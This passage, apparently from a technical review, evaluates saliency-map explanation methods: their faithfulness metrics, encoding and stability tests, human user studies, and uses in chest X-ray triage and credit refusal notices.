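Iterated integrated attributions, which extends integrated gradients to several layers of a network, ranked first on this metric for every network. Members of the same team invented the method, so an independent test would be useful. The researchers report similar trends when they replaced the black pixels with blur or noise.

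The metric can give a good score to a map that finds no evidence for either label. Suppose the model gives "husky" a probability of 0.90 and "shih-tzu" 0.05, a gap of 0.85. If a map marked only irrelevant background, the gap would stay at 0.85 until the blacked-out area reached the dog, so the map would score well. Attention rollout's result also raises doubts about the metric. In its standard form, attention rollout takes no target label and produces the same map for both labels, yet it beat the transformer version of Grad-CAM, which can distinguish between them.

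These scores therefore don't show which ordinary maps respond to the label. A biologist comparing one antibody's maps for several target molecules would learn more from a direct check. If the maps for two targets differ in one region, the biologist can alter that region and see whether the predictions for those targets respond differently. Altering the region is necessary because noise also changes from label to label.

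### Changing how the input is encoded

Some changes to an input should not change the saliency map. In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues proposed a test that adds a constant to every input value and adjusts the network's biases so that the output stays the same. A method fails if it produces different maps for the original and adjusted networks.

The linear model from the first section, f = 3x1 + x2, outputs 13 at the input (1, 10). Adding 10 to both features gives (11, 20), where the adjusted model, 3x1 + x2 − 40, also outputs 13.

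| Method | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Input times gradient | 3 and 10 | 33 and 20 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 and 10 | 33 and 20 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moved to (10, 10) | 3 and 10 | 3 and 10 |

After the shift, input times gradient and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline rank x1 first instead of x2. But the baseline (0, 0) no longer means the same thing, because the old zero is now 10. If the baseline is shifted with the data, integrated gradients gives its original result, so the failure is a problem with default baselines more than with the method. Input times gradient has no baseline to shift, so its users have to decide which encoding makes zero meaningful.

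### Stability against responsiveness

Stability tests make small changes to the input and measure how much the saliency map changes. A large change in the map may accurately reflect the model rather than indicate a defect. In the capped model, min(x1 + x2, 1), for example, the input (0.5, 0.45) is just below the cap and (0.55, 0.5) is just above it. The inputs are 0.07 apart, and the output rises from 0.95 to 1.

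| Method | Map below the cap | Map above the cap | Distance the map moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1.41 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.45) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.04 |
| A constant map | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

Max-sensitivity, the measure from Yeh and colleagues, would rank the constant map first and the vanilla gradient last, even though the gradient correctly changes at the cap.

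Users who want to know how much each input contributes have reason to want a stable map here, because x1 and x2 contribute almost the same amounts on both sides of the cap. A developer who wants to know how the next small change to an input will affect the output needs a map that jumps at the cap. A stability score is therefore useful only for comparing methods that measure the same thing, and only alongside a check that the map changes when it should.

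A saliency map that is stable under random noise can still be manipulated deliberately. Sarpong and Commey describe work in which attackers produced arbitrary maps while hardly changing the prediction.

### Whether maps mark what matters or what stands out

In a well-known success for saliency methods, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used LRP on a model that classified photographs of horses and cars. The maps marked a photographer's watermark that appeared unevenly across the two classes, and the researchers concluded that the model was using it as a shortcut. In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues asked in *Feature salience* whether the maps would have marked the watermark anyway, because it stands out.

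They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset:

- Confounded: a pale, translucent watermark appears on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats.
- Balanced: the watermark appears on half of each, so it carries no information about the label.
- No watermark: the network never sees it in training.

The researchers trained small convolutional networks on each version of the data, with five random starts for each of five data splits. They measured performance as the probability that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. The networks trained on confounded data learned the shortcut, scoring 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 when the watermark was balanced. The networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on every kind of test image.

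The researchers then made maps of the same test photographs with and without the watermark, using deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which combines ideas from SHAP and integrated gradients) and two versions of LRP. They calculated

relative importance = average score of the watermark's pixels / average score of all pixels

after dropping the signs. If maps reflected the shortcut, this ratio should have been much higher for the networks that had learned it. Instead it was around 2 for images with the watermark and around 1 for images without it, whichever data the network had trained on. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

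The study had two controls that use no model, an edge-detection filter and the raw brightness of the image. Both gave results much like those of the saliency methods. Moving the watermark to random positions made little difference.

To separate brightness from edges, Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest, and trained the networks again. The pictures and the accuracy were essentially the same. But the watermark now lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, and the result for integrated gradients reversed in two of the three training settings. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark extra importance, which suggests they follow edges more than brightness. The reversals are expected from the constant-shift example, because a pale watermark is far from zero in one encoding and close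 to it in the other.

A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of the whole image. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not lightness had been a clue to the label in training. The fifth, deconvolution, reacted to the change only in networks for which lightness was informative, as a good method should.

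The researchers conclude that low-level properties of the image dominate these maps, largely regardless of the model. Their experiments support this only for the methods, settings and small networks they used. They did not test the vanilla gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion. Dropping the signs may also have hidden a real difference between the networks, as it did in the randomisation tests.

A watermark with no information about the label can still affect a network's output. Networks that had never seen one in training scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 on balanced ones, so the watermark did affect them, and a faithful map would show some of that effect. Clark and colleagues did not measure how much the watermark changed each network's output on individual images, so nobody can say exactly how far the ratios should have differed.

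The result is still a serious problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because a map that highlights the watermark would look much the same for a network that had learned no shortcut. The map can be a reason to test the watermark, but to find out whether the network relies on it, a developer has to remove it from some images, add it to others and compare the predictions.

### Which failures rule a method out

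A failed test should disqualify a method only for uses that depend on what the test changed.

| Failure | Uses it rules out | Uses that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| The map stays the same although the model and its outputs have changed, and a correct map would differ | Debugging, auditing, comparing versions of a model | Illustrating what the network's structure alone picks out |
| The map changes only in its signs | Any use that displays absolute values | Uses that display or calculate with the signs |
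| The map stays the same for labels that depend on different evidence | Asking why the model chose one label over another | Explaining a model with a single output, such as a risk score |
| The ranking changes with the encoding | Comparing maps from systems that prepare their data differently | Work within one system, with a baseline chosen for its encoding |
| The map jumps after a change that should not matter | Comparing repeated scans of one patient | Studying small changes, if the model's response jumps too |
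| The map marks prominent objects whether or not the model learned to use them | Treating the map as proof of a shortcut | Listing suspects for a direct test |

Guided backpropagation is hard to justify for the uses in the first and third rows. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks show that it can respond to training, but a user would have to check that it does so for their own network, and the vanilla gradient did equally well on the same tasks. Integrated gradients is easier to justify because its failures come largely from hidden signs and a poor baseline, both of which a user can correct.

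## Whether people read saliency maps correctly and benefit from them

People can misread an integrated gradients map even when it uses a sensible baseline and shows the signs of the scores. Perceptibility concerns the step from the scores to what a person believes. Researchers have measures for both of its parts, minimality and perceptual correspondence, but most of these measures use only the scores and the model. Researchers need experiments with people to learn what they see in a map and whether it helps them.

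### Measuring minimality

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, measure how concentrated a map is by dividing its highest score by its average:

sparsity = highest score / average score

On a ResNet-50 that identified bird species, Grad-CAM's maps had a sparsity of 5.28 and RISE's 6.63. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a narrowly focused map may be easier to understand, but they leave testing this on people to later experiments. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how narrowly a map is focused. It is 0 when every feature has the same score and approaches 1 as the total score becomes concentrated in a single feature.

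Another test, which Boggust and colleagues list under minimality, requires running the model. The tester picks a threshold for the model's output and checks whether any marked feature can be removed without the output falling below it. If so, the map marks more features than necessary.

These measures can conflict with faithfulness. For example, suppose a model averages ten features, f = (x1 + ... + x10)/10. If every feature is 1 and the baseline is 0, the output is 1 and each feature contributes 0.1, so the accurate map is flat. The table compares this map with two inaccurate ones, using a threshold of 0.5.

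| Map | Highest over average | Gini index | Can a marked feature go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for all ten features | 1 | 0 | Yes, any five can |
| 0.2 for five features, 0 for the rest | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| 1 for one feature, 0 for the rest | 10 | 0.9 | The output is only 0.1, so the map never reaches the threshold |

The first two measures give the accurate map the worst possible result and the most misleading map the best. Checking completeness wouldn't expose the inaccurate maps, because all three maps add up to 1. The threshold test rejects the single feature, but it ranks five features above ten, and 252 different sets of five would pass equally well.

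Gomez and colleagues also rescale each map before measuring it, so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 1. For the flat map, this divides 0 by 0. If one of the ten scores rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the ratio is 1.09 before rescaling and 10 afterwards, so an almost flat map gets the best possible result. Software that rescales scores for display likewise shows the viewer one bright feature and nine blank ones.

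Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity does not take the model's output into account, and offer it as a complement to other metrics. Sparsity is a reasonable way to choose between two maps that are about equally faithful, but a user who maximises it alone will favour methods that leave things out of the map.

### From scores to colours

Gomez and colleagues call a map perfectly calibrated if the brightness of any two regions, S1 and S2, is in the same ratio as their effects on the class score, v1 and v2:

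S1 / S2 = v1 / v2

A region that looks twice as bright as another should have twice the effect on the network's output. The deletion correlation tests this by masking the picture region by region, starting with the highest score, and correlating each region's score with the resulting drop in output. The insertion correlation instead correlates the scores with the change in output as a blurred picture is restored region by region. For five saliency methods on the bird network, the deletion correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with RISE the highest. The insertion correlations ranged from −0.12 to −0.04, close to what random scores would give.

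A correlation is a looser test than the definition requires. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with drops of 11, 12 and 13, although the third region is three times as bright as the first and has only 18 per cent more effect. Computing either correlation also requires running the model on off-distribution inputs, as Gomez and colleagues concede. Boggust and colleagues describe calibration as the most direct test of perceptual correspondence, but it compares the scores with the model's behaviour and involves no screen or viewer, so it is closer to a faithfulness metric.

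The display can distort accurate scores. Suppose five regions score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 100. The next table gives their brightness, as a percentage of the maximum, under three common ways of turning scores into colours.

| Display | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 8 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 100 |
| Clipped at 8 | 13 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
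| In proportion to the square root | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 100 |

The first display looks like a single bright region on a dark background. Clipping reveals the weaker regions but makes the last two look equal, although one score is more than 12 times the other. Taking the square root keeps the order but makes the weakest region look a tenth as important as the strongest, when its score is only a hundredth as large. Gomez and colleagues produced this effect on a photograph of a bird by reshaping the scores from Score-CAM. The resulting maps looked very different but had identical deletion and insertion results, because those metrics use only the order of the scores.

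Rescaling can also move zero. For example, rescaling to the range 0 to 1 turns scores of −0.2, 0 and 0.8 into 0, 0.2 and 1, so the feature with no effect gets a faint tint and the one that counted against the label disappears. A scale with one colour for positive scores, another for negative scores and white for zero avoids this. If each map is rescaled separately, a map whose highest score is 0.01 looks as strong as one whose highest score is 10, so maps that will be compared need the same scale.

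### How people read highlighted text

Readers may misjudge colours even when the display is accurate. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 English review sentences with the words shaded in red. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence was to a model that supposedly judged sentiment. The shades were random, so they had no connection with a word's length or meaning.

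The shade had by far the strongest effect on people's ratings, but they did not go by colour alone. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and fell as sentences got longer. Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings too. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter, so the rating was partly a judgement of plausibility rather than a reading of the map.

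Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 English speakers and scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, and most of the other effects appeared in one or two. These controlled experiments are better evidence of a length bias than the anecdotes from Tenney and colleagues' prompt-colouring tool, though they don't show that the bias led anyone to a wrong decision.

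The third study also tried two remedies. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, because every word gets a bar of the same width. Adjusting the shades to cancel predicted misreadings stopped the ratings from drifting over the session but introduced a different word-length bias. Neither remedy removed most of the other biases.

The shading of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia, and found the word-length effect again. When the shades were random, a darker word on the left made a moderately shaded word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York". Darker neighbours that were not part of the same phrase made a word seem less important. When the shades showed SHAP values,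 neighbours still affected the ratings, but within phrases the effects came from the word on the right.

This difference makes it hard to write a rule that corrects each word's shade for the effect of neighbouring words. Jacovi and colleagues present their study only as proof that such effects exist, but they question whether tools should display scores word by word. Scoring "New York" as one unit would at least stop the two words from influencing each other.

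### Overlap with regions that people marked

Many evaluations avoid user studies by comparing maps with regions that people marked in advance, such as the outline of a dog. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the marked region:

pointing-game score = hits / (hits + misses)

Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a region, for example by keeping every pixel above a threshold:

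IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

If people marked 100 pixels, the map marks 80 and 60 are in both, the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5.

Both measures reward plausibility, because neither formula contains the model's output. Suppose a network tells huskies from wolves by the snow behind them, and people have outlined the animals in 100 test photographs. A method that correctly marks the snow in every photograph would score 0 on both measures, while one that traced the animals without using the network would score close to 1.

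Boggust and colleagues warn that evaluators should use such comparisons only when they know that the model relies on the marked regions. Researchers can arrange this by building the dataset themselves, as Yona and Greenfeld did with their digits and shapes. Even then, a network might use only part of a marked region, such as a dog's ears. If the ears cover 5 per cent of the dog, a map that marks exactly the ears has an IoU of only 0.05, though it still scores a hit in the pointing game. The pointing game is too easy when objects are large, because a random pixel will hit an object that fills 60 per cent of the picture 60 per cent of the time.

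Overlap is the right measure for locating objects, as Simonyan and colleagues did when they drew boxes from gradient maps. But a method can locate objects well and still explain predictions badly, or the reverse.

### Whether maps help people predict a model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps help people learn how a model behaves. The earlier result that vanilla gradient maps were poor for backgrounds and good for leaves comes from this experiment. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from 723 of them, about 30 in each group for each task.

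Participants went through three rounds. In each, they studied five photographs with the model's predictions and one type of map, then predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs without maps, so they could not read the answers off the maps. One comparison group saw no maps. A control group saw maps of what stands out in a photograph, calculated without the model, to check whether any added image would make people pay more attention.

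The table shows each group's accuracy across the three rounds, divided by the accuracy of the group without maps. A value above 1 means the maps helped.

| Map during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Vanilla gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
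| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control, without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the final round with the husky model, which relied on backgrounds, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted the model's answers correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for people without maps. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly on this task. Vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

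Colin and colleagues conclude that the tested methods aren't useful for understanding failures on ImageNet, the source of the fox photographs. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one pair of species, kit foxes and red foxes, which they chose because the model often confused them. They suggest that the maps didn't help because a map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map marks the ears of both foxes, a viewer still doesn't know whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour. The marked regions looked more alike in the tasks where maps helped less, which fits this explanation, but three tasks are too few to confirm it.

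They also compared usefulness with faithfulness, as measured by deletion, and found a weak and possibly negative relationship. Some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. This is good evidence against using deletion scores to choose a method for people, but weaker evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter, because deletion tests only one kind of claim about a model and its results depend on how the software removes pixels. On the husky task, people did slightly worse with the control maps, which contained no information about the model, than with no maps.

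Simplicity did not reliably predict usefulness either. The researchers estimated each map's complexity from how well a standard image format compressed it. On the husky task, the simplest maps were the most useful, but the results for leaves were inconclusive.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People often want to know whether to accept a prediction, which is a different task from learning a model's rule. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants and four explanation methods: Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable. Two of those networks justify a prediction by matching parts of the picture to patches from training images.

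Participants who saw one prediction with its explanation found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the main task, they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the right one. The researchers hid the class names so that people could not choose just by recognising the object. Participants chose correctly about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

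These headline figures cover more than saliency maps, so they don't measure Grad-CAM alone. A low score also doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful. If a network mistakes a crow for a raven because of the bird's beak, a faithful map marks the beak, and it may look as sensible as the map for the correct label. The viewer needs to know about birds to judge whether the beak is good evidence.

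Participants nevertheless liked having explanations. They said they would switch to a model without them only if it was, on average, 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the setting. Their willingness to give up that much accuracy is hard to justify by how well the explanations helped them find the right answer.

### What smoothing and adversarial training change

Changing either the saliency method, as SmoothGrad does, or the model can produce cleaner maps. In the last section's stability example, the vanilla gradient of the capped model moved by 1.41 as the input crossed the cap. With noise of σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad gives about (0.57, 0.57) for the input just below the cap and (0.43, 0.43) for the input just above it, a change of only 0.20. SmoothGrad is far more stable, but neither of its maps gives the correct effect of a very small change, which is 1 below the cap and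 0 above it.

Adversarial training changes the model instead. For each training example, the software searches for the small alteration that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered version. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied how this affects gradient maps. They also tried adding to the network a filter that blurs an early layer's activations. The filter is unrelated to SmoothGrad's noisy copies.

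Their reason for expecting an effect comes from a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth function. The vanilla gradient is the slope of H multiplied by the weights w, so the map can change only as fast as that slope does:

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ (largest curvature of H) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

Training that makes the model less curved should therefore make its maps more stable. The argument doesn't cover ReLUs, whose slope jumps at a corner, so the evidence for ordinary networks has to come from experiments. The table shows results for vanilla gradient maps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

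| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Gini index (high is sparse) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Relative output stability (low is good) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ROAD (high is good) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less sensitive to noise added to the input. But relative output stability got worse. This measure divides how far the map moves by how far the model's outputs move, so a higher value is worse. The increase could be partly because the outputs also became steadier. For example, if training reduced the map's movement from 0.20 to 0.15 and the output's from 0.10 to 0.05, the ratio would rise from 2 to 3 even though the map moved less.

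Blurring recovered little of the loss on CIFAR-10 and more of it on the other two datasets. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that blurring preserves faithfulness, as measured by ROAD. Most of their results support this, but the ROAD score for integrated gradients on pictures of clothing fell from 0.31 to 0.28 with blurring. Comparing ROAD scores across models is also risky, because one model may lose accuracy more easily than another when pixels change.

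The largest drawback is that the model becomes less accurate. On a set of larger photographs, accuracy fell from 96.3 per cent with ordinary training to 70.8 per cent with adversarial training, and to 66.6 per cent when blurring was added. Some users will accept this in return for a model that is harder to attack. It doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing model, because the cleaner map comes from a different network.

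### Ratings of trust and gains in accuracy

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate 60 vanilla gradient maps from the three kinds of model on a scale from 1 to 5. The students did not know which model each map came from.

| Rating | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
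| Based on the map, I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58 per cent found the blurred model's map the easiest to understand. Some praised it for matching the object better, which is again a judgement of plausibility.

In their ratings, students preferred these maps, but the study had no task in which better understanding could lead to more correct answers. On the two datasets in the study, the ordinary models were wrong about 10 per cent of the time and the other two about 20 per cent, yet students trusted the ordinary models' maps least. The adversarially trained models do resist attacks far better, but the students could not have learned that from a saliency map.

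Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, did measure accuracy. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed skin conditions in ten photographs with help from a model. The model listed the clinical signs it had detected, such as "plaque" or "scale", and participants could correct that list and see whether the model's diagnosis changed. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps.

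The group with maps got 49 of its 60 diagnoses of photographs right (81.7 per cent), and the group without them got 45 of 60 right (75.0 per cent). This difference is inconclusive, because the p-value was 0.09 even in a one-sided test for whether maps helped. Both groups agreed with the model about equally often (80.0 per cent with maps and 81.7 per cent without), so there was no sign that the maps made people follow the model more.

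The questionnaires would not have shown any benefit, because the group with maps gave the explanations an overall score of 0.67 and the other group gave them 0.68. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model, and the groups with maps did better than those without in some comparisons and worse in others. Ratings and accuracy do not always change together, so anyone who claims that a method improves decisions needs to measure the decisions.

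### When readability is part of accuracy

Readability doesn't matter when a program processes the scores, for example to average them over a dataset. A person who will check every marked feature against the model can give up some accuracy for a cleaner map, because a feature marked by mistake only leads to one unnecessary test. Omitting a relevant feature is worse, because nobody will think to test it, so a search that must find every cause should not start from a heavily pruned map.

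When people act on a saliency map without checking it, the belief they take from it is what counts. Suppose two words contribute equally to a decision and get equal scores, but the reader thinks the longer word mattered more. The scores are faithful, but the reader is wrong about the model. A bar chart of the same scores would give this reader a more accurate picture of the model's behaviour than shaded text.

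Users can often make a map easier to read without changing the scores, by using bars, a common colour scale or printed values. They can also score larger units. For example, the model that averages ten features has an exact map with only two entries of 0.5, one for each group of five features. Keeping one feature and dropping the other nine would make the map even shorter, but it would be false. SmoothGrad and adversarial training are also acceptable if the reader knows that a SmoothGrad map describes average behaviour around the input and that a map made after adversarial training describes a retrained model.

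## Choosing a method for three users: a clinician, a lender and a model developer

Even a readable saliency map with accurate scores helps only if users can answer their question with it. A clinician has to decide whether to believe a particular finding on a radiograph. A lender has to explain why a model refused a particular applicant, and a developer wants to know whether a model has learned to rely on something irrelevant. These users need different methods, and each can answer part of their question without a saliency map.

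### A clinician with a chest X-ray

A model flags pneumonia on a radiograph, and the software shows a heatmap beside the flag. The radiologist could use the map to find the area that prompted the flag or to judge whether the flag is wrong. Vendors offer heatmaps as a safeguard, assuming that readers will notice when a model relied on the wrong area. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether maps contain the information this safeguard requires.

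For a radiograph, the absence of a feature should mean healthy tissue. Many tools use black instead, but Boggust and colleagues warn that black pixels can mark a fracture. Suppose a model's fracture score is 5 × (0.8 − x), where x is the brightness of one pixel and healthy bone has a brightness of 0.8. A black fracture line crosses the pixel, so x = 0 and the score is 4. Integrated gradients multiplies the slope, −5, by the distance between the pixel and its baseline:

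| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Distance from the baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy bone (0.8) | 0 | −0.8 | 4 |

With the black baseline, the only pixel that shows the fracture gets no credit, and a completeness check wouldn't reveal the problem. The same can happen with a pneumothorax, because the trapped air is also dark. A white baseline would hide pale signs such as the cloudy patches of pneumonia. Averaging over real radiographs is safer, and Chapagai and colleagues used 50 of them as the background for SHAP. For LIME, they replaced the missing regions with zero. Zero is black in raw pixel values but mid-grey in an image scaled from −1 to 1, so a hospital should ask its vendor which scale applies.

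The choice also depends on access and computation. A hospital that buys its software may see only the maps the vendor provides. Chapagai and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP on no more than 500 radiographs per site because of the computation required. LIME needed 1,000 altered copies of each radiograph. Grad-CAM needed only one forward pass through their convolutional network to produce maps for all 14 labels.

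Earlier tests mostly checked whether saliency maps mark the right place. In a chest X-ray benchmark that Saporta and colleagues published in 2022, the maps located findings less accurately than radiologists did. Chapagai and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on 520 findings from that benchmark. The highest point of the map fell inside the reference outline 57.5 per cent of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1 per cent for a vision transformer. The radiologists' rate was 88.8 per cent.

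The newer study goes on to ask whether a map can reveal that a particular flag is wrong. The researchers trained both models on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on new ones from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether a given finding was present. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the flags were false positives, depending on the model and site. For each map the researchers calculated

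enrichment = (share of the map's total score inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

A map that puts 80 per cent of its score in a chest covering half the image has an enrichment of 1.6, and a uniform map has an enrichment of 1. Before the analysis, the researchers set out three hypotheses:

1. At a new hospital, maps of the same finding become less concentrated on the chest.
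2. False positives have less concentrated maps than correct flags.
3. Adding enrichment to the model's confidence makes errors easier to detect at a new hospital.

The first hypothesis held for the convolutional network within individual findings. Its maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps became less concentrated for some findings and more concentrated for others.

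The second mostly failed. The table shows how often a correct flag from the convolutional network scored higher than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence here is the distance between the model's output and its decision threshold.

| Site | Enrichment of the Grad-CAM map | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

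For the third hypothesis, the researchers built an error detector from the model's confidence and how closely its predictions for a radiograph and its mirror image agreed. They fitted it with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients. Enrichment brought no meaningful gain at any site, and the confidence intervals rule out an improvement above 0.011 on the scale in the table. In Hanoi, it made the convolutional network's detector worse by 0.023. Among NIH flags of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the detector treated concentration as evidence of error. In Hanoi, however, concentration was a sign that a flag was correct.

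Grad-CAM also passed the weight-randomisation test on both models, so a method can respond to what a model has learned without helping users find the model's mistakes. For this convolutional network, the map should add little to the class score, because its average before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero equals that score minus a constant. If the score is 3 and the constant is −1, the cells average 4. The map therefore adds only the location of the evidence, and the evidence for a confident false positive usually lies in the chest too.

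Enrichment treats the whole chest as one region, so a map that marks the wrong lung can score as well as one that marks the diseased spot. The NIH labels came from written reports and contain errors. No radiologists used the maps, so the study can't show what a trained reader would have noticed. Chapagai and colleagues do cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a biased model.

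To decide which flags to doubt, a hospital should start with the model's confidence. Keeping the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags cut the share of false positives in Hanoi from 56.6 to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it only to 50.3 per cent. The hospital should also reset the decision thresholds using its own cases. At Stanford, the same network caught 0.8 per cent of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), down from 42.4 per cent at the NIH, although it still ranked the radiographs fairly well. Grad-CAM is easier to justify as a way to show which area led to a flag. When the network correctly flagged a finding at Stanford, the map's highest point fell inside the radiologists' outline 68.7 per cent of the time.

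### A lender that refuses an application

When a US lender refuses credit, the principal reasons it gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". This requirement appears in *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender may not omit a principal reason, even if the factor's connection with creditworthiness is unclear. It need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help.

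This rule survived the changes of 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew guidance that explicitly applied the accuracy requirement to complex algorithms, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that the statute and the commentary still contain the requirement. Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 ended the use of statistical analyses to identify discriminatory lending, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists two other changes, neither of them to the notices.

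For a lender, the absence of a bad feature means the value that an approved applicant would have had. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, built a procedure on this comparison at the bank Wells Fargo. It has four steps:

1. Choose an approved reference applicant.
2. Group strongly correlated fields, such as several records of late payment.
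3. Calculate each group's Shapley value, with the reference applicant as the baseline and the log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), as the output.
4. Report the groups with the largest values.

A lender owns its model, so it has the access most methods need, but it can't use gradient methods if the model uses decision trees. Nair and colleagues also reject LIME where the refused and approved applicants are far apart, because a straight line that fits near one may not fit near the other. Their own procedure needs 1,024 runs of the model for ten separate fields, but only 32 if the fields are combined into five groups. With so few runs, the lender can calculate exact values, which come out the same every time.

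Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on 50,000 simulated customers. One refused applicant had an 85.8 per cent predicted chance of default, against 1.6 per cent for the reference applicant. The table compares the scores with and without grouping.

| Factor | Fields scored separately, then added | Fields scored as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments (three fields) | 4.55 | 4.48 |
| Age of credit history | 1.57 | 1.79 |
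| Use of available credit (two fields) | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Balance (two fields) | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| Credit inquiries (two fields) | 0 | 0 |

If scored separately, the three late-payment fields would fill three of the four places in a letter. Grouping them also avoids unlikely combinations, such as an applicant with a large sum past due and no late accounts. However, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes, the lender can't tell from a group's score which field to name. "Revolving credit" might mean a high balance or a low limit, which the applicant would need to address differently. The table also shows that a lender can't get a group's score by adding its fields' scores.

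The choice of reference matters more. Another applicant in the demonstration had a 29.4 per cent chance of default, just above the limit of 25 per cent. In log-odds, the applicant was at −0.88, the limit at −1.10 and the reference applicant at −4.12. The procedure divided up the whole gap of 3.24 between the two applicants, but only 0.22 of it, or about 7 per cent, separated this applicant from approval. The rest was the distance by which the reference applicant fell below the limit.

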